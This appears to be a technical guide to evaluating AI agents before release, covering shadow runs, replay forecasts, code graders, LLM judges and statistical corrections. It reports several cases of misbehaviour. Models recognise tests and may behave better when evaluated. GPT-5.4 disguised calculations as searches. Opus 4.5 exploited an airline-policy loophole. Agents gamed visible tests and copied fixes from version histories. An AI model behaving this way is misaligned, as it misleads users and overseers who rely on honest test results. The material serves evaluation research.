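The new version must not act on what it reads, because if both versions issue a refund, the customer gets the money twice. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sending the new version's tool calls to mocked or read-only copies of the company's systems and comparing its output with what the production version did. The library described in docs.rs' *Crate agent_shadow_mode* records the call the agent was about to make and returns a placeholder instead of running the real function.

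Placeholders can cause errors. Suppose the new version issues a refund, receives a placeholder that reads "success", and then looks up the order to confirm. The real database shows no refund, so the agent may try again or apologise for a fault that exists only in the test. A better mock keeps track of the changes the agent would have made. Some calls that look harmless also need blocking, such as an identity check that texts a code to the customer.

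Shadow runs also share the main weakness of replay. The customer is answering the current version, so once the two versions' replies differ, the customer's later messages no longer respond to what the new version said. Fin uses hidden runs more narrowly. It may first run a change "dark at 0%" so that engineers can check errors and response times before 1% of traffic gets it.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they wanted to forecast. They asked another model to pick the real run from a pair. At first, it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers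 gave the tool simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and results, and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may still recognise a realistic-looking test as a test. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of some behavioural tests. If a model behaves better when its surroundings look like a test, the offline score will be too favourable, and evaluators can't detect this from the score alone.

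Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real use or tests. In every group of conventional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of runs as tests, largely because of obvious cues such as an exam-like format. It labelled only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act differently if it does, but tests built from real conversations contain fewer clues. The problem persists in newer models; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names awareness of testing as a limitation of its alignment results.

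### How well replay predicted live behaviour

OpenAI uses those replayed conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a judge flags any misbehaviour. After release, the researchers apply the same judge to the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates. In one published forecast, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies.

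OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports fairly close forecasts of misbehaviour rates, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a misbehaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical estimate would be about 7 or 15.

OpenAI's usual tests rely on hard prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, much like a task set drawn from past failures. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with replay in 13 cases where a live rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the hard prompts did so in 7, which is about chance. The table gives three examples from the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, with live rates and replay estimates per 100,000 replies. The researchers made the estimates for this step retrospectively.

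| Disallowed content | Live rate | Replay estimate | Unsafe replies to hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 27.5 → 38.6 | 24.1% → 29.4% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 69.4 → 53.0 | 58.4 → 65.0 | 5.4% → 6.6% |

Violent wrongdoing more than doubled on the hard prompts but fell by almost half in live use. Both methods predicted the wrong direction of change for sexual content, and replay badly underestimated the rise in harassment.

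A forecast that nothing would change was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer to the actual rate than that forecast for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and was no better on average. Among the types whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which matter most to a release decision, replay came closer for 8 of 11. Replay's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale, but a no-change forecast would achieve most of that too, because some types of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

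Replay's least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and production. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error, due to changes in what users asked, would have been a factor of about 2.5.

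The GPT-5.4 forecasts were not strictly made before release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved their method after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the baselines, and replay compared less well with the corrected versions.

Recent conversations from the product itself gave the best forecasts. With public chat logs from 2023 and 2024, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 instead of 1.75, which may still be good enough for a team with no logs of its own. OpenAI has since used a similar simulation for GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

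The ChatGPT forecasts cover only the next reply, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve them. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For a support agent, the same approach could estimate how often a new version will falsely promise a refund, but not how many customers' problems it will solve.

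## Grading with code: tests, state checks and their errors

A database query that checks for a promised refund costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer every time, so Anthropic recommends code graders wherever they can do the job. But code checks only the conditions someone wrote, and audits of well-known benchmarks have found that those conditions are often wrong.

### What code can check

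Coding agents are the easiest to grade this way because software projects already have tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with two sets of tests, which the agent can't see (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after a correct fix. An agent that stops a crash by deleting the feature that crashes might pass the first set but should fail the second. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

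For agents that work in other software, the equivalent is a *state check*, which inspects the database or files when the trial ends. In WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the grader for a shopping task checks the shop's records for the order. Code can also read the transcript to check which tools the agent called and with what parameters, or to enforce a limit on turns, tokens or cost.

### One refund, check by check

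In the task with two similar orders, a customer bought two kettles, order 48213 for $40 and order 48377 for $45, and the first arrived broken. The company allows refunds of up to $100 once the agent has verified the customer's identity. The grader compares the database at the end of the trial with its starting state.

| What the grader reads | Condition for passing | Mistakes it catches |
|---|---|---|
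| Refund records | Exactly one new refund, of $40, for order 48213 | No refund, two refunds, the wrong order or the wrong amount |
| Support ticket | Status is now "resolved" | Paying the customer but leaving the ticket open |
| All other records | No changes except log entries | Cancelling the second order or overwriting an address |
| Tool calls | A successful identity check came before the refund | Paying somebody who isn't the customer |
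| Length | No more than ten turns | Making the customer repeat everything |

The word "exactly" matters in the first row because a grader that only checked whether a refund existed would pass an agent that paid twice. In *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, the data company Toloka graded agents on 711 business tasks by the exact final state of the database. GPT-5.6 scored lower than GPT-5.5, often because it found the right information and then kept acting, creating duplicate records. On the tasks that GPT-5.5 reliably passed and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two-thirds of the failures were extra actions or wrong values.

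A companion task in which the policy forbids the refund is harder to grade with code, because an agent that does nothing would pass the database checks. Code can check whether the agent looked up the order and replied, but a judge has to decide whether the reply explained the refusal.

### Partial credit and forbidden actions

The simplest rule is that a trial passes only if every check passes. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue a refund is better than one that fails immediately. A team might give 20% for finding the right order, 20% for verifying the customer and 60% for issuing the refund.

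Average partial credit can be misleading. An agent that earns 40% on each of 100 tasks has the same average as one that completes 40 tasks and earns nothing on the other 60, but the first agent completed no tasks. Partial credit helps engineers find where an agent gets stuck. A release decision should also take into account the share of tasks completed in full.

Anthropic found it too rigid to also grade the agent's path by requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not expect. For example, if the customer gives an email address, the agent can use it to find the order instead of asking for the order number. A grader that requires a lookup by order number would wrongly fail that agent.

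The exception is an action the agent must never take. The refund record looks the same whether or not the agent verified the customer first, and reading a stranger's address changes nothing in the orders table. The grader has to look for such actions in the transcript. Under the weights above, an agent that skipped the identity check would still score 80%, which is far too generous. A better formula is

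score = *g* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …),

where each *c* is 1 if a check passes and 0 if it fails, the weights *w* add up to 1, and *g* is 0 if the agent took a forbidden action and 1 otherwise. The rule "no refund before a successful identity check" still leaves the agent free to do everything else in its own way.

The company also has to decide how to treat mistakes that the agent fixes. If an agent refunds the wrong kettle, then notices and reverses the payment, the final balance may be right, but a real customer would have seen the money come and go.

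### Good work marked wrong

In CORE-Bench, agents try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then tried the model in Claude Code, a less restrictive harness, and reported several grading errors. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, attributes the rise from 42% to 78% to the harness and the rise from 78% to 95% to corrected grading.

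The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the result of another run. The range narrowed as the three results varied less, and when they were identical it was a single number, so tiny rounding differences counted as failures. In an example from Anthropic, 96.12 failed because the expected answer was 96.124991… Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation. The maintainers accepted Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

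These errors mattered less when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them. As agents improve, faulty tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a hand-corrected score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Other agents may have lost points to the same errors, so it is fairer to compare automatic scores. Opus 4.5's automatic score was 78%, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness.

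A grading error can also favour one model over another. In several tasks in METR's long-task benchmark, agents were told to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. An agent told to reach 90 would fail if it stopped at exactly 90. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. In a wider clean-up, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the benchmark's 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily game the tasks.

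The tau2-bench loophole that Anthropic defended in its guide is less clear-cut. The simulated airline forbids changes to basic economy flights, and the grader counted a refusal as the correct response. Opus 4.5 instead upgraded passengers to a higher cabin, where changes were allowed, and then changed the flight. In other trials, it cancelled the booking and made a new one. But in the model's system card, Anthropic describes this as following the letter of the instructions over their spirit. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that they can't be changed would probably want the agent to refuse too.

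When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every route to a change, the model stopped looking for one. Anthropic also corrected other faults in the airline tasks, with a large effect on the comparison between models:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

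The original grader hid a ten-point difference between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It also put Sonnet 4.5 seven points ahead of Opus 4.1, a lead that disappeared after the corrections. The older tau-bench had similar problems. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version maintained at Princeton, keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that broke the airline's own policy.

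OpenAI found faults on this scale in SWE-bench Verified, although experts had already screened its tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

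The sample consisted of tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the share of faulty tasks should be lower in the rest of the benchmark. Even if every other task were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the benchmark. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure real progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken. Human engineers, five per task, found 249 broken. The other 445 tasks were not examined as closely, so the true number could be higher.

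### Bad work marked right

Tests can also pass work that a user would reject. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

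Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR used that figure as the baseline and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

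Some of these rejections were for poor style, which the tests were not meant to check. In more serious cases, the patch broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study with much larger code changes, found worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of the passing patches that METR reviewed was ready to merge.

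The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a patch for only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and because a maintainer can reject a patch for its style even if the tests were wrong to fail it.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was that models had been trained on the answers. The issues and their fixes are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible from the description alone. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned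 the release that introduced the required parameter. A fix recalled from training may be good code, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new bug.

Agents can also aim to pass the tests instead of doing the job. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to build, along with tests of each feature that the agents could run as often as they liked. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, so the visible score was a poor guide to whether the program worked. The gap between the two scores tended to be largest for the largest programs. Some agents had written code that satisfied the visible tests without doing what the specification asked. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as gaming, which seems too strong. Weaker models had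 larger gaps, and many of their failures could be honest attempts at programs they weren't able to build.

On SWE-bench Pro, some models copied existing solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

How a team scores such trials can matter more than anything else about the test. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

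Weak tests are easy to overlook because nobody complains when an agent passes. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers identified tests that accept incomplete fixes as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, but the agent-assisted review identified them as the main problem in only 4.1%. For a coding agent, hidden tests that combine features can catch some incomplete fixes. The equivalent for the refund agent is to check the records that should not have changed.

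### Reading the transcripts

Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Marius Buleandra, who works on agents at Anthropic, compared two models on data-analysis tasks. The newer model scored nine points higher. Before reporting the result, he read the transcripts and found that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows returned, to its database queries. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

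Arize does not describe the defect, but a harness that mishandled very long results would produce this pattern. Both models would write correct queries, but only the one that asked for fewer rows would get a usable result. The comparison would then be wrong even if the grader scored every final answer correctly. If the production harness had the same defect, the newer model really would do better there, but repairing the harness would be a cheaper way to get much of the benefit.

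A team can carry out a similar audit before it relies on a score:

1. Test the grader on trials with known answers. For the refund task, the reference solution should pass. An agent that does nothing, one that pays twice and one that skips the identity check should all fail.

2. List the tasks on which the old and new versions got different results, and read both transcripts from the point where they diverge. Some differences will be luck. Look for a tool result, an error message or a grading decision that explains the rest.

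3. Sort the failures by cause. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used four categories for 150 failed trials: the agent failed, the grader rejected valid work, the task was broken, or there was too little evidence to tell.

4. Read passes too. If the team reads only failures, its corrections can only raise the score, and if it reads only the new version's failures, they will favour the new version. The researchers behind *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of office documents, read all 413 correct transcripts from their two best models and found no shortcuts. A random sample is more practical for most teams, but 30 clean passes are weak reassurance. If one pass in ten were undeserved, a sample of that size would still miss the problem about 4% of the time.

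5. For larger numbers, let a judge look for suspicious passes first. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) screened 3,810 passing transcripts this way, though its authors labelled only 39 by hand to validate the process. METR flags suspicious trials with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and then METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has several people review them before anyone changes a score.

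6. Apply each correction to both versions. If only the grader was wrong, the team can re-grade the saved transcripts and final states. If the harness or the task description was wrong, both versions have to run again, because the agents might have acted differently.

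## Grading with language models and people

Code can't check whether an agent explained a refusal clearly, so a language model acting as a judge, or a person, has to read the reply. A judge is fast enough to read every conversation, and people set the standard it should meet. Both make mistakes that can change which version of the agent looks better.

### Writing the judge's instructions

According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake is making one judge look for too many kinds of error. An engineer can't tell from a low score for "overall quality" whether the agent was rude or wrong. With a separate judge for each type of failure, the engineer can act on the verdict and a colleague can check it.

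Suppose a customer wants a refund for a kettle bought eight months ago, and the company's limit is 30 days. The judge could receive the policy, the customer's request and the agent's reply, with these instructions:

- *Pass* if the reply says that there will be no refund and gives the 30-day limit as the reason.
- *Fail* if the reply gives no reason or a wrong one, or leaves the customer expecting a refund.
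- *Unknown* if there isn't enough evidence to decide.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a judge without an "unknown" option has to make up a verdict when it lacks evidence. A person should read the cases marked "unknown". If the team drops them instead, and the new version produces more of them than the old one, the two versions are no longer compared on the same tasks.

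hamel.dev warns that irrelevant context can make a judge less accurate, and suggests removing one piece at a time to see whether the judge's agreement with human labels changes.

It also recommends pass/fail verdicts over scores from 1 to 5. People disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose the middle score to avoid a hard decision. A team can track gradual progress with several pass/fail checks, such as one for each of five facts the reply should include.

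A *pairwise* judge reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. This can reveal differences too subtle for a pass/fail check, but the better reply may still be wrong, so a team deciding whether a new version is good enough to release also needs pass/fail verdicts.

### Checking the judge against people

The team compares a judge's verdicts with human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong. hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure. Between 10% and 20% of these can go into the judge's prompt as examples, and about half of the rest are for refining its instructions. The team keeps the remainder for one final test, because a judge adjusted many times to fit the same examples may do worse on new ones.

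A judge's accuracy depends on its *sensitivity* (Se), the share of good replies that it passes, and its *specificity* (Sp), the share of bad replies that it fails. Some guides, including hamel.dev's, treat a failure as the "positive" result, which swaps the two definitions.

Suppose people label 100 replies and find 80 good and 20 bad. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 72 of the good replies and fails 19 of the bad ones, so it agrees with people on 91. Even a judge that passes every reply would agree with them on 80.

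*Cohen's kappa* allows for this. It is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader passes and fails replies. In this example, people pass 80% and the judge passes 73%. By chance, they would both pass a reply 58.4% of the time and both fail it 5.4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.638 and kappa is about 0.75. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

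*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of chat answers that experts compared in pairs, raw agreement was about 85% and kappa was about 0.48. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, which probably raised it.

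A judge that ranked high on one benchmark could rank low on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can identify objectively correct answers. A team choosing a judge therefore needs labels from its own conversations.

### How Nubank tested its judges

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank did this for an agent that helps customers find out where their bank card is. Nubank defined five criteria and collected between 90 and 888 cases for each. Three analysts who knew the business labelled every case and explained their decisions in writing, and the majority label counted as correct.

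The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and it began with a short handwritten "starter" prompt. A program called GEPA then improved the prompt over about 500 rounds. A stronger model examined the judge's errors, read the analysts' explanations and proposed changes. Gupta and colleagues used 70% of the cases for this and tested the result on the other 30%. They reported accuracy for four of the five criteria:

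| Criterion | Labelled cases | Always guessing the majority label | Starter prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reissue failure | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Customer input verification | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Card delivery data check | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Response conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

On customer input verification, the starter prompt scored 69%, which was worse than always guessing the majority label. Without that baseline, the judge could have seemed mediocre but usable. On the card delivery data check, even the optimised judge was wrong in about one case in four.

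The optimised judge's 88.9% accuracy is less certain than the margin of zero reported by Gupta and colleagues suggests. That margin covers only repeated runs on the same test cases, and there were just 27 of them (30% of 90). The judge got 24 right, while always guessing the majority label would have got 21 (78%). Given so few cases, a 95% interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 72% to 96%, which includes the majority baseline.

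They also checked whether seven models gave the same verdicts on card reissues. With the starter prompt, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was zero because the smaller model gave every case the same label. This is hard to reconcile with the 77.8% accuracy in the table, since a judge that always gives the same label would score about 51% at best. With the optimised prompt, kappa rose to 0.745 between those two models and reached 0.950 between GPT-5 and o3.

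But two models can agree because they followed the same misleading instruction and made the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both, as OpenAI did with all seven. GPT-4.1-mini's 82% accuracy on card reissues corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.64 with the analysts. The models' agreement shows that the new prompt was clearer, but human labels are needed to measure how often following it led to the right verdict. Nubank used these judges to rule out unpromising versions before testing others on live customers.

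### Position, length and family

A judge with *position bias* systematically favours an answer because of where it appears in a pair. Norman and colleagues showed judges each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, but the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points. Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal this bias, because a biased judge can give the same verdict every time. Qwen was among the most repeatable judges.

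Position bias has become less of a problem in newer models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that five language models from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. It is still easy to check for position bias by judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends.

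The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used only one set of instructions and ordinary answers, which are an easier test than answers deliberately padded with filler. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found that some strongly preferred a wordier answer with the same meaning. Most of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) also preferred longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. All five usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete, so an instruction to penalise length could make their verdicts worse.

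Length bias matters most in a comparison of two versions when the change makes replies longer or shorter. At Nubank, replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 made the agent more verbose. A judge biased toward long answers would have given the new version an undeserved advantage on any criterion other than verbosity.

Judges can also favour text from their own model or model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this particularly concerning because it can undermine the validity of the whole evaluation. The judges in *MM-JudgeBias* tended to score their own outputs higher, but in *Judging the Judges*, the family a judge preferred wasn't consistently its own. According to hamel.dev, using the same model as agent and judge is usually fine if the judge agrees with people on a narrow pass/fail question.

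That advice works for a prompt change, when the same model writes both versions' replies. The team should be more careful if it is replacing the agent's model with one from the judge's family, because the judge may favour a familiar style even if model names are removed from its input. Fin combines judges from different model families to detect unsupported claims, and treats disagreement between them as a sign that a person should look at the case.

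Cheaper judges, such as *typed decision models*, may bring biases back. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues found that eight of them were on average 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models and more consistent, but all eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. If a team made its support agent more cheerful, the agent's score could therefore drop sharply even if its answers were just as good.

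### Judges that gather evidence

If an agent writes "Your order left our warehouse on Tuesday", an ordinary judge can tell whether the sentence is polite but needs the shipping record to check whether it is true. A judge with tools can look up that record, run code or search for a source before reaching a verdict.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges built around extra checks with three that only reason before answering. On RM-Bench, a set of paired answers, the best judge with extra checks scored 83.7% and the other four scored between 50.2% and 66.9%, while the simpler judges scored between 70.4% and 73.9%. On JudgeBench, the best simpler judge scored one point higher than the best judge with extra checks.

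These comparisons don't isolate the value of the checks, because the judges used different underlying models. The benchmarks also supply finished answers, most of which a judge can assess without looking anything up. They are therefore weak evidence of how much tools would help a judge grade a support agent, whose success often depends on a database.

Each lookup adds time and cost, and the judge may choose the wrong record or misread the right one. Retrieved text may also contain instructions that manipulate the verdict. Read-only access at least prevents the judge from changing the records it checks. When the team knows in advance which record matters, as with the refund for order 48213, a fixed query is cheaper and more reliable. A judge with tools is more useful for claims the team could not predict, such as the one about the warehouse.

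### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the pass rate. Let *θ* be the true share of good replies. The judge passes a fraction Se of the good ones and wrongly passes a fraction 1 − Sp of the bad ones, so the measured pass rate is

*p* = *θ* × Se + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for *θ* gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend, which dates from a 1978 paper on medical screening:

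*θ* = (*p* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With *p* = 0.70, Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, the corrected rate is 0.65 / 0.85, or about 0.765. As a check, if 765 of 1,000 replies are good, the judge passes about 688 of them and about 12 of the 235 bad ones, for a total of 700.

The raw score was too low here because the judge rejected far more good replies than it accepted bad ones. The same judge would give too high a score to an agent that rarely succeeds. If only 10% of the agent's replies were good, the judge would pass 13.5%.

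In practice, the team has only estimates of Se and Sp, and their uncertainty carries over to the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *θ*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of replies that the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad replies that people labelled to test it.

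Suppose the judge graded 1,000 replies, and the team estimated Se and Sp from 50 good and 50 bad ones. The 95% margin around 76.5% would be 8.4 percentage points, compared with about 3.3 if both rates were known exactly. Grading an unlimited number of replies with the judge would reduce the margin only to 7.7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels. Labelling 75 good and 25 bad replies instead of 50 of each would reduce it from 8.4 to about 7.4 points, because sensitivity matters more when most replies are good.

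Resampling is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the output of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. It gets an interval by repeating the correction 10,000 times, each time drawing a new sample of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity.

With a margin this wide, the judge may not be worth using. If people labelled 100 randomly chosen replies and the team ignored the judge, the margin would be about 8.3 points, slightly narrower than the 8.4 with the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Using the human labels directly would have been more precise for all seven. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough that using the judge was more precise.

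Judges still save labelling, because a team can reuse Se and Sp for the next version. But that works only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions' replies.

### When the judge is less accurate on one version

Suppose first that the judge has the same sensitivity (Se) of 0.90 and specificity (Sp) of 0.95 for both versions. The measured difference is then the true difference multiplied by Se + Sp − 1, or 0.85, so a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.7. The new version still looks better, and dividing the measured gain by 0.85 recovers the true gain.

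In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) shows what happens when the judge's sensitivity is three points lower for the new version. For example, the judge might reject slightly more of the new version's good replies because their style is unfamiliar.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63% | 65% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 87% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 95% |
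| Good replies that pass | 0.63 × 0.90 = 56.70% | 0.65 × 0.87 = 56.55% |
| Bad replies that pass | 0.37 × 0.05 = 1.85% | 0.35 × 0.05 = 1.75% |
| Measured pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% |

A true gain of 2.0 points now appears as a loss of 0.25 points. The lower sensitivity lowers the new version's score by 0.03 × 0.65, or 1.95 points, which is more than the 1.7-point gain the judge would otherwise have shown. In this example, any drop in sensitivity of more than about 2.6 points would hide the improvement completely.

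More tasks don't help, because they only reduce the effect of luck. The judge rejects an extra 3% of the new version's good replies however many it reads, so the measured difference settles at −0.25 points instead of the true +2.0. With 1,000 tasks per version, the 95% margin is about 4 points, and the team would probably call the result inconclusive. With a million, the margin is 0.14 points, and the team could wrongly become confident that the new version was worse.

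The team can fix this by having people label replies from both versions and estimating the judge's accuracy separately for each. To show a three-point difference in sensitivity clearly, it would need about 870 good replies from each version. If the team knows only that sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than three points, then by Schultzberg's formula the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 3.2, which is too wide a range to resolve a two-point difference.

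Language-model judges can favor the less accurate model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used two judges to compare two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge scored it 12.7 points lower and the other 11.5 points lower.

Applying one shared correction to both models made the result worse, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind Qwen. The correction divides by Se + Sp − 1, a measure of accuracy called *Youden's J*, so a small J magnifies any mismatch. J was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but its lead of 13 to 15 points was far too large.

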